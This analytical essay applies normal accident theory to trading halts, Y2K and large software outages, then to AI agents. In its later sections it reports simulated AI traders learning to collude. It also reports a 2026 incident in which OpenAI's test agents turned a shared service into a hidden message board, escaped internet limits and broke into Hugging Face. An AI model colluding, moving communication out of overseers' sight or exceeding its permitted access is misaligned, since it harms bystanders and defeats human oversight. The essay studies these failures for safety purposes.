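On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This does not mean that the breaker failed, because investors in March 2020 had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a pause could not change that. In the flash crash there was little reason for prices to stay low, so a few seconds were enough to bring buyers back.

South Korea has had the same experience more recently. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a 20-minute halt on 28 July, after the main share index fell 8 percent. The index still closed 10.84 percent down, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). The next morning the exchange used a sidecar, a milder measure that suspends only program trading, for five minutes. About an hour and a half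 later it had to halt all trading, for the eighth time that year. It did so again on 6 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

### AI trading agents

Studies of AI traders still rely mostly on simulations. In 2025 the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simulated traders that learned by trial and error could learn to collude without communicating or being told to cooperate, and earned more than they would under competition. Testing each trader alone would not have revealed this. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress raises their profits, and then act to make such stress more likely.

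Other results are more reassuring. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists who study financial stability, repeated a laboratory experiment on herd behavior with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information, although instructions to maximize profit could make them herd. None of these studies shows how often AI agents disturb real markets. Exchanges' existing trading pauses should work against AI agents as well as older programs, because they respond to prices regardless of why a program is selling.

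### Pauses where no exchange can halt everyone

A pause is harder to arrange outside a market. An exchange sees every order it handles and can refuse them all at once. It can also set a price threshold for a halt in advance. A 15-minute halt seldom endangers anyone, and exchanges can cancel some trades afterward. AI agents that send messages, order supplies and change files for different companies have no common operator, and no single number indicates trouble. Their users cannot take back a message that someone has acted on. The Korean sidecar would also be hard to copy, because websites often cannot distinguish agents from people.

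Even exchanges find it difficult to halt trading at the same time. In March 2020 the CME did not receive the automatic signal that halted share trading. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute after each trigger. About 4,400 contracts traded in those minutes. In the flash crash, high-frequency traders had traded six times as many in 14 seconds. The call worked because the exchanges already knew whom to contact and had rehearsed. A 2022 SEC release sets out rules requiring exchanges to join industry-wide tests and to analyze any halt within six months.

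Some operators could still impose a pause. A company can hold its own agents' actions for review, and the owner of a cloud service can do the same where automated programs might interfere with each other. A model's developer can cut off every agent that runs on it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this also stops agents that are working properly.

Agents that pause independently could also repeat the mistake of 2010. Suppose several hospitals use agents to order drugs, and each supplier's agent stops taking orders when demand looks abnormal. If one supplier's agent stops, its customers turn to the other suppliers, whose agents then see abnormal demand and stop too. The hospitals would be unable to order from any supplier, even though each supplier followed a cautious rule. To prevent this, the suppliers would need to agree beforehand on when to pause and who should keep filling urgent orders.

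## Y2K as a forecast that could be checked

In late 1999, Perrow applied his theory to the world's computers, a few weeks before many of them were due to misread the date. Anyone could compare his forecast with what happened in January.

### The two-digit date

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. The software engineer Martyn Thomas recalled in a lecture (Thomas, 2017) that programs commonly assumed every date fell in the twentieth century. Such a program would treat 00 as 1900, and in 2000 it would calculate that a loan made in 1998 had lasted 00 − 98 = −98 years instead of two. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explains in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that the programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners updated their equipment.

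In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes how the fault could spread through one business. In 1986 he worked for a British bank that was installing new accounting software. His boss noticed that the software would begin to fail in 1999, first on 180-day deposits, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on ordinary accounts. The directors had already approved it and would not reconsider. The bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

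The fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, looked like a common-mode failure on a huge scale. Systems from different suppliers could have it because programmers everywhere had adopted the same convention. A backup computer with the same fault would fail at the same moment as the main one. Chips inside industrial equipment could also have the fault, and the equipment's owners often did not know where those chips were.

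The systems also depended on one another. Anderson cites Thomas's point that European air traffic relied on more than 200 systems besides air traffic control, including fuel pipelines, ticketing and customs clearance. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, describes a more dangerous chain of dependencies in Russia and Ukraine. Reactor monitoring systems there could not handle the new date, so operators might have had to shut the reactors down. A shut-down reactor still needs electricity to pump cooling water. Plants burning coal, oil and gas could not supply both the reactors and the population, and their automatic controls had date faults too.

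### What Perrow expected

Perrow added a postscript on Y2K to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, published that November. "Y2K could be the quintessential Normal Accident", he wrote. He thought nobody could fully anticipate the small failures or imagine how they would interact, and tightly coupled systems could turn them into a cascade. He also thought computer programs and embedded chips had grown much like the old refineries he discussed elsewhere in the book, whose processes people had modified and linked for longer than any current employee could remember.

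Perrow was particularly skeptical about electricity. The body responsible for the North American grid's reliability had reported that the industry was "ready". He objected that "ready" meant prepared to cope with failures, not to avoid them, and that the industry was still busy with deregulation.

A forecast that something "could be" the case commits the forecaster to very little. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the new edition, describes what Perrow thought each outcome would show. Breakdowns and social chaos would support his argument that critical systems were too computerized and too tightly linked. A quiet New Year would mean either that the systems were less interdependent than people thought or, more likely, that the preparations had worked. Only lower interdependence would have counted against his argument, and he had said in advance that it was the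 less likely explanation.

Other forecasters took more risk. Archives of IT records that Forrester Research predicted serious failings in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations. Anderson gave a seminar at Cambridge University in July 1998 at which he put a probability on each outcome:

| Outcome for Britain | Anderson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours | 5% |
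| Lesser disruption, such as failures of local utilities | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

He meant the 5 percent only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and he thought his view was fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. The actual outcome was closest to the last row.

### The repairs

The Senate committee's closing report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), cites the Commerce Department's estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K. The federal government spent roughly $8.3 billion of that. Worldwide estimates ranged from the research firm IDC's $320 billion to a Newsweek journalist's $500 billion. Nobody had agreed on what to count, and some of the money paid for new computers that organizations would have bought anyway.

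The cost to a single company was small, usually less than 1 percent of operating revenue according to Umpleby, so managers could start work before they had a budget for it. Many other countries began late. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and the US official in charge of Y2K thought half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. By the next meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of more than 170 countries had a serious national program.

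The experts did not know whether the repairs would be enough. Umpleby quotes Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute, who said of the American grid, "We did not know that it would work." His colleagues had done everything they could think of, but they might have missed something.

### What broke

The Senate committee found hundreds of reported failures but no major disruption in the United States or abroad. These are some of the American cases on its list:

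| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seven nuclear power plants | Minor faults in systems not related to safety, which staff fixed quickly |
| A military intelligence satellite system | The ground station failed shortly after midnight, Greenwich time |
| Medicare, the health insurance program for older people | A bank delayed $50 million in payments by one day |
| Police dispatch in the Navajo Nation | Seven of eight servers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January |
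| Slot machines in Delaware | 800 machines shut down after reading the year as 1900 |
| Utility bills in Manatee County, Florida | Intended repairs scrambled the bills, and 20,000 customers got correct ones a month late |

At a conference of Y2K managers in late January, Umpleby heard that 80 percent of failures had been insignificant, 16 percent had briefly interrupted a service and 4 percent had caused a significant interruption.

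The committee could not verify every case or prove that the date had caused it. It also thought most failures would never become public, because nobody had a reason to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, reported no incidents to an international monitoring center, although reliable news services had reported some. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were simply embarrassed (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Companies could hide problems such as payroll errors, but missing reports are unlikely to change the overall result because no government could have hidden a national power failure.

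The Florida bills fit Perrow's view that safety measures cause failures of their own. In Milwaukee, a telephone company had to reprint a section of its directory because its updated software had introduced so many errors. But these were component failures, and neither seems to have spread to other organizations.

### Whether the repairs made the difference

Mussington (2002) notes in *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a RAND study, that people still disagreed about whether the Y2K repairs had prevented a catastrophe or the fears had been overstated. The best evidence would come from similar systems that nobody had repaired.

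The committee's list includes a few failures in systems that had not been upgraded. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. So the fault was real and the upgrades mattered. But these failures were small, and they don't show what would have happened if a large bank had not repaired its central ledger.

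A larger comparison seems possible between countries. Anderson noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums on Y2K, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic had similar equipment and were doing nothing. He wrote that "they could not both be right". January 2000 was quiet almost everywhere, so the countries that had spent little appeared to have been right.

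That conclusion is too quick, because repairs did take place in many of the countries that started late. Italy appointed a coordinator only in late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began to check with the main utilities, they told him the work was done. Umpleby attributes this to multinational companies, which had been helping their Italian suppliers without informing the government. Countries that started late could also copy methods from those that started early, or turn their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix, and many had less equipment to repair. The comparison is therefore between countries with more and less visible programs, and it provides little evidence about what would have happened without any repairs.

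Anderson's inspection of Cambridge University is better evidence of exaggeration, because he published it three weeks before 1 January 2000. The university had over 150 departments, colleges and institutes, with equipment ranging from hospital devices to particle accelerators. Most systems were fine. Many of the others only needed their date changed by hand, and manufacturers had supplied fixes for the expensive machines. The university had to replace some items, including several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the faults found would have seriously affected the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. His finding does not cover electricity and other supplies the university bought from outside.

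Expert estimates for embedded chips had also been far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent. For a plant with 1,000 chips, the early estimate implies 20 to 30 failures at once. Under the later one, only about one plant in 100 would have any failure, and about one in 20,000 would have two or more if chips failed independently. Chips of the same model would tend to fail together, so the true share with two or more was probably higher. Still, Perrow's kind of accident requires several failures to interact, and most plants had none.

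Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Large financial and administrative programs probably needed the repairs, but people had greatly overestimated the danger from embedded chips. The committee judged the whole effort justified, but it had spent nearly two years urging organizations to do the work.

### How much slack there was

Perrow's theory also predicts that failures in tightly coupled systems will spread, but most of the Y2K failures did not. Some power equipment failed on New Year's Eve, for instance, but other plants supplied the missing electricity and customers noticed nothing. In Russia and Ukraine, staff ran the fossil fuel plants by hand, which broke the chain that had threatened the reactors.

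Müller (2000) writes in *Y2k “Seven Months After”* that most assessments had assumed the risk was greater than society's ability to find substitutes for whatever failed. In Perrow's terms, they had assumed too little slack. Anderson had suspected otherwise because of a bomb that the Irish Republican Army set off in London's Bishopsgate in the early 1990s. It destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks could not reach their data for days, but nobody reported that any firm had closed as a result. At Cambridge, too, someone could replace a failed electronic door lock with a metal one in half an hour.

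Operators had also created slack by shutting down a lot of equipment before midnight and keeping extra staff on duty. According to one report that Umpleby cites, electricity consumption was a third of normal. The first business day was 3 January, which left time for repairs. The systems were therefore more loosely coupled during the date change than on an ordinary working day. They kept working, which shows that people can loosen such systems when they know when trouble will come. It doesn't show how tightly coupled the systems normally were, which nobody had measured beforehand.

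### Whether it was a fair test

A defender of Perrow could say that Y2K could never have been a normal accident, because nobody foresees the interaction that causes one. Cambridge had been teaching its computer science students about the date fault since the mid-1970s, and Perrow himself called Y2K a rare potential disaster "that we can see coming".

The defense is only partly convincing. Perrow's claim was about interactions among failures, which he thought nobody could imagine, and knowing the date of the original fault would not reveal them. He also chose the example himself. If a cascade had followed, he could reasonably have counted it as support for his theory, so the absence of one should count as some evidence against it.

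Y2K was an unusually fair test in one respect. Perrow calls an accident normal only if people had made a serious effort at safety. That is hard to establish after most accidents, but thousands of organizations clearly made such an effort before 2000. A major cascade of failures despite their work would have been a much clearer normal accident than Three Mile Island. No such cascade happened, although one success cannot show that the chance was zero.

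Another difficulty is that the forecasts affected the outcome. Umpleby pointed out in 2000 that dire predictions can motivate people to make repairs that then make the predictions wrong. This effect also distorted what experts said. The manager of a large British project expected little damage but kept quiet, because he needed senior managers to stay worried enough to support the work.

### How much a failed forecast can refute

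How far a quiet New Year should weaken the theory depends on how strongly the theory predicted trouble. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that Perrow was right about these systems. Suppose also that, after all the repairs, a quiet New Year had a 70 percent chance if he was right and a 95 percent chance if he was wrong. After the quiet New Year, the probability that he was right becomes

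(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

The forecast failed, but the theory's probability fell by only eight percentage points. If Perrow had said that disruption was 90 percent likely despite the repairs, a quiet New Year would have had only a 10 percent chance if his theory were true, and the theory's probability would have fallen to about 10 percent. With his cautious forecast, it would take eight such quiet events to bring it below 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet New Year was only weak evidence against the theory when the forecast said "could be." Evidence can count against normal accident theory only if its supporters say beforehand how likely an accident is, in which systems, by when, and with what precautions in place.

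George Washington University (1999) collected forecasts of this kind at a conference that September, where speakers estimated what would happen so that others could check the estimates afterward. Umpleby had expected academic interest to rise in January. Instead the press and the public lost interest as soon as it was clear that little had gone wrong, and he feared that researchers would never study the episode properly.

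Forecasts about AI agents can meet the same standard. A forecaster could give the probability that, within two years, a fault in one model will stop essential services at several organizations for more than a day, assuming that each has tested a substitute. Two years without such a failure would count against a high estimate. Y2K is a poor guide to that probability because its repair teams knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could shut equipment down the evening before. A company whose agents share an undiscovered fault would not know what to fix or when to shut the agents down.

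## How large software services live with failure

Large internet services always contain undiscovered faults. Their programs depend on one another in ways nobody can fully map, and a failure can spread within seconds. By Perrow's criteria, these services are complex and tightly coupled. They fail often but usually recover within hours, which makes them the strongest practical challenge to his pessimism.

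The best-documented way of running large software services is site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google developed more than 20 years ago. Google's *Postmortem Culture* calls outages inevitable, given the size of the company's systems and how fast they change. SRE teams therefore put as much effort into keeping failures small and short as into preventing them.

### Deciding how much failure to allow

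An error budget is the amount of failure a team agrees to accept. If the team's target is for a service to be available 99.9 percent of the time, the service can be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. Teams can also count requests. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day, with a target of answering 99.99 percent of them, so it can fail to answer 250 a day. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, they release only urgent fixes until the service has recovered.

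Google does not aim for 100 percent reliability because each further improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the last, and users would rarely notice. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time cannot tell whether a service is 99.99 or 99.999 percent reliable.

An error budget limits harm by slowing down changes, which trigger most outages, but it doesn't make the system simpler or add slack. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of outage reviews from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37 percent of outages, and new configuration, meaning settings and data files, triggered 31 percent. Google attributed 17 percent of root causes to "complex system behaviors", but it did not define these as Perrow would, so the figure is not a count of normal accidents.

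The budget also partly addresses Maas's worry about deadlines, because developers agree to the rule before any particular launch depends on it. Google concedes that the budget works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

### Keeping failures small

Engineers first release a new version to a small share of users, a practice called canarying. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20 percent of the requests it receives but gets only 5 percent of the traffic, so 1 percent of all requests fail. Canarying limits the harm but does not make the system simpler.

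If the new version does worse than the old one, software can automatically restore the old one, which is called a rollback. This adds slack because the old version serves as a spare. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that teams "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Staff can then stop the harm before they understand its cause, which weakens an important link in Perrow's theory. The operators at Three Mile Island could not return the reactor to its condition of an hour earlier, so they had to work out what was wrong first.

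Load shedding means refusing some requests so that a service can handle the rest. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that handles 10,000 requests a second but starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will probably not save it, because most servers are already down. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. Refusing requests early limits harm and preserves slack, but it also adds complexity. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues report that engineers tried a risky form of load shedding during a YouTube outage in 2016 and caused a cascading failure.

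Large companies also run copies of a service in separate regions. Google advises having enough capacity to handle peak load even if the two largest clusters of servers are out of service. If the peak load is 19,000 requests a second and each cluster can handle 5,000, the company needs four clusters and runs six, with the extra two providing slack. Separating the regions also reduces complexity, much as dividing the sky into sectors did for air traffic control, but it does not protect against a fault that every region shares. In March 2020, a hidden bug in a model of network device that Google used across its network caused a large regional outage, though important traffic got through on another network.

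Engineers look for such weaknesses by causing failures on purpose. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes an annual companywide exercise at Google that lasts several days. If an exercise reveals an unplanned connection, engineers can reduce complexity by removing it. Exercises also keep staff in practice. Google warns that a team that has very few outages may turn a short one into a long one.

After an incident, staff write a blame-free review. They assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for changes to the system that would have helped. This guards against the hindsight that Perrow criticized in accident investigations. Some of the changes a team makes after a review can reduce the system's complexity, but others, such as an extra check, may add to it.

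### Two files that went everywhere at once

CrowdStrike's security software works deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a data file for detecting new kinds of attack, which crashed millions of machines, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to software released that February. The software's definitions allowed such files to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a specific check of that value, and the attempt to read it caused the crash. A separate checking program had approved the file because it was also written for 21 values.

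Several faults combined, but one test of the 21st value would have exposed the problem. Afterward, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed and could not restart normally. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were online again.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine learning model to detect bots, and every five minutes a database query produces a file listing the traits the model uses. Engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded a limit of 200 traits, and the program that handles web traffic crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network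 within minutes to respond quickly to new bots.

The engineers were updating the database gradually, which is normally a precaution, but here it made the fault harder to understand. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Three hours after customers saw the first errors, staff restored most traffic by using an earlier version of the file.

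Google's guidance treats configuration files and programs as equally risky, and following it would probably have limited both outages. The outages are therefore evidence that the methods matter and that skilled companies do not always use them. Both companies had a reason to hurry, because attackers change their tactics quickly. As Scharre noted about weapons, an opponent can make slack in a system a disadvantage.

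### How Amazon's automation erased an address

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, is harder to blame on a missing precaution. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS has to change the address records constantly as it adds and removes equipment, so it automated the work. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can continue.

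1. One Enactor took a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly put one of them into effect.
3. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
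5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force. Every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared, and the records were left in a state that no Enactor could update. Staff had to repair them by hand.

The loss came from the timing of the Enactors' actions, although each Enactor followed its instructions and no machine had broken down. The race could not have happened without more than one Enactor. Hagen and Perrow saw this danger in duplicate parts, but with only one Enactor, AWS would have had no backup when that one failed.

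Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. During the database failure, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost regular contact with many of them. When the database returned, this system tried to contact them all again, but there were so many that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

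Newly started servers then had to wait for their network settings. A safety system tested some of them before their connections were ready, identified working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. The repeated changes overloaded the safety system, causing it to remove more capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

The failure mostly stayed within the Virginia region. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those copies, and servers that were already running in Virginia kept running. But a defect made Redshift, a data analysis service, look up user groups in Virginia, so its customers in every region lost one way of running queries for about an hour and a half. Outside AWS, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

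| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did several failures interact? | Yes | Yes | Mainly working parts interacted |
| Was it unforeseen, and incomprehensible at the time? | Unforeseen, but engineers soon understood it | Yes, for about two hours | Yes, especially the later stages |
| Was there too little slack? | Yes | Yes | Yes, until engineers reduced the load |
| Had the organization made a serious effort at safety? | Mixed | Mixed | Apparently yes |

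The AWS outage is a stronger candidate for a normal accident than Three Mile Island, which fails the last question. The main reservation is that the evidence comes from AWS, which has an interest in showing it was careful. Engineers have also long known about faults that depend on timing, and checking the plan's age again at the moment the addresses were replaced could have prevented this one.

The database failure alone lasted almost three hours, which is as much downtime as a 99.9 percent error budget allows in four months. But most services were working again the same day. Perrow was right that such a system can have this kind of accident despite serious precautions, but the outage does not support the conclusion that inevitable accidents are intolerable.

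### Faults that are always present

CrowdStrike's software had contained its fault for five months before the crash, and Knight Capital's router had contained one for years. Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain several faults, because removing them all would cost too much and every change can introduce new ones. The systems run partly broken, and people keep them going by adapting. They have so many defenses that one fault rarely causes a disaster. An accident needs several faults to combine, so Cook considered it a mistake to look for a single root cause. He also warned that technology which removes frequent small failures can create rare large ones, as AWS's address automation may have done.

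Cook offered these general propositions with little data. If every complex system contains hidden faults, finding some after an accident does not explain why that system failed when others didn't. His account is more useful as a reason to prepare for recovery, since inspection will never find every fault.

### Google's search for failures that have not happened

Treynor Sloss, who created SRE at Google, and a colleague now doubt that learning from outages is enough (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024, *The Evolution of SRE at Google*), because some losses, such as privacy breaches and destroyed data, have an error budget of zero. Reviews of past failures also provide little guidance about new kinds of failure.

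Google has therefore adopted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on work by Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose criticisms of Perrow came up earlier. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands each one can give, and the information it receives in return. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller:

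- did not give it when needed
- gave the wrong command
- gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long

Finally, they look for ways this could come about, including false information.

Google's example is a major outage in 2021, caused by a program that reduced the computing allowance of any internal service that was not using all of it. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, and cut its allowance below what it needed. As a precaution, the program waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object. But it did not notify anyone, so, as at Three Mile Island, people had time to act but did not know about the problem.

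Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes weeks of engineering time and that analysts have found hundreds of possible failures. They don't estimate how many of these would have happened without the analysis, or compare the analyzed systems with similar ones that weren't analyzed. Still, STPA has an advantage for AI, because analysts can ask what a wrong command would do without knowing why a neural network might give it.

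### When the first failure is too costly

The main objection to relying on this record is that internet companies can learn by failing. Google could study thousands of outages because it survived them and restored its services, but an organization whose first serious failure is a catastrophe cannot collect such a record.

Staged release has the same limit. If the service with 2.5 million requests a day sends 5 percent of them to a new version, that version receives 125,000 a day. A fault that affects one request in five will be obvious almost at once, but a fault that affects one in a million has only about a 12 percent chance of appearing on the first day. If the rare fault produces an error message, engineers can correct it later with little harm done. If it shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, the harm occurs the first time the fault appears, and a rollback cannot undo it.

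In that case Google would consider shutting the whole service down while engineers investigated. This works because a contacts service is harmless when it is off. An airplane cannot stop in midair, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

Whether a failure is reversible also depends on who bears the harm. AWS restored its address records, but during the outage people calling companies that used its call center service heard busy tones or silence. A shop's customer could call again the next day, but someone calling about a medical emergency might not have been able to wait.

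Despite this objection, SRE can help with dangerous systems. Engineers can rehearse failures, study near misses and use STPA before an accident happens. They can also make some actions reversible by keeping backups or delaying the effect. But Google developed these habits by learning from frequent real outages, so its record is weak evidence of how well they would work without such outages.

### Which uses of AI resemble an internet service

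The same AI model can be in either situation, depending on what people let it do.

| Use of AI | Can people undo a serious failure? | What SRE methods can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text for a person to check | Usually. The person discards the draft | Most of the methods apply |
| Changing a copy of a program | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Most of the methods apply |
| Paying bills or writing to customers | Partly. A bank may recover money, but a customer has read the message | Spending limits, delays and small trials reduce the harm |
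| Handling private records | No, once they reach an outsider | Prevention matters more than recovery |
| Controlling weapons or drug doses | No, if someone dies | Rehearsals and hazard analysis, but no safe way to learn from real failures |
| Publishing a model's weights | No. The developer cannot recall the copies | Testing has to come before release |

An outage at an AI provider is usually reversible, as long as its customers can wait or switch. A harmful error by a working model may not be, and automatic rollback will miss it if nothing signals that the answer is wrong. Cloudflare had this problem on a small scale when an older version of its traffic program kept running with the bad file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots then turned real people away.

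Companies can make some uses of AI easier to reverse without changing the model. For example, instead of deleting customer files immediately, an agent could move them to storage for 30 days. The company would also have to tell the files' owners, which Google failed to do in 2021.

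## Incident reports from deployed AI systems

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of what goes wrong with their agents and vehicles, so anyone can now ask the four questions about AI as well as older software. The fullest accounts are of a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets online. No customer was using these agents, but the incident harmed a bystander, because Hugging Face had no part in the tests.

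### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It gave each agent a task in an isolated virtual computer. It left out some of the safeguards on its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but many installed software packages through the same internal service, where one agent could leave text for others to read. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had begun to use this service as a message board in May, during earlier training runs.

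| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | They did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The service broke down under the agents' activity, and staff found that agents had gained control of it | They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests |
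| 8–18 July | Apparently nothing, although the agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July | The tests continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led them to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the tests |

Rebuilding the service in July also erased the messages as a side effect. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

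After the restart, agents got past the limits on their internet access and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and private code. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of those agents took part in the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI took three more days to connect the intrusion with its own tests.

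### Three explanations

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies Perrow's term to the incident. It compares the intrusion with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that was meant to measure the early internet but overwhelmed some 6,000 computers. The essay argues that society should accept such accidents and learn from them.

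The essay does not work through Perrow's criteria, but there is a better case for its title than the one it makes. The shared service was a common-mode connection between agents that the designers thought they had separated, much as the gash in the *Dauntless Colocotronis* connected the cargo to the engine room. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks that may have had no solution, models that hardly ever gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Testing a single agent on a solvable task would probably have revealed none of this.

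The security engineer Marius Horatau sees a more ordinary failure. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), he points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another and then gave them all a shared component with network access. A component that every agent can write to and read from works as a message board, even if nobody intended it to. Engineers who build isolated environments, such as those in web browsers, have long assumed that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not make this assumption.

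His account explains how the agents could communicate, but OpenAI's first repair was an ordinary security repair. Staff closed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents were exchanging messages again a day after the tests restarted, because nothing had changed their tendency to look for help. Models from other companies have the same tendency. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes simulations with 70 to 100 agents, running on models from Anthropic and Google, in which agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later traced it to misaligned strategies, meaning ways of pursuing a task that its developers did not want. Still, a more thorough security repair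 would have worked better. OpenAI later removed the shared service from this environment, which cut the connection even if the agents still tended to look for help.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blame management in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that talk of rogue agents hides human decisions, and they describe a 64-day sequence of failures, from the first observation in May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the models involved. The tests had stopped after 55 days. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, makes a similar point about how OpenAI set up the tests: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor at the school, suggests that competition is a motive, because it gives a company little incentive to impose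 safety controls that its rivals do not.

Nguyen and colleagues have the dates right, but their labels rely on hindsight. They call the June alert "overridden", though the staff on call saw strange behavior in a test that was supposed to make agents attack software. Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the staff had received that month. Perrow made the same point about the warnings before Three Mile Island.

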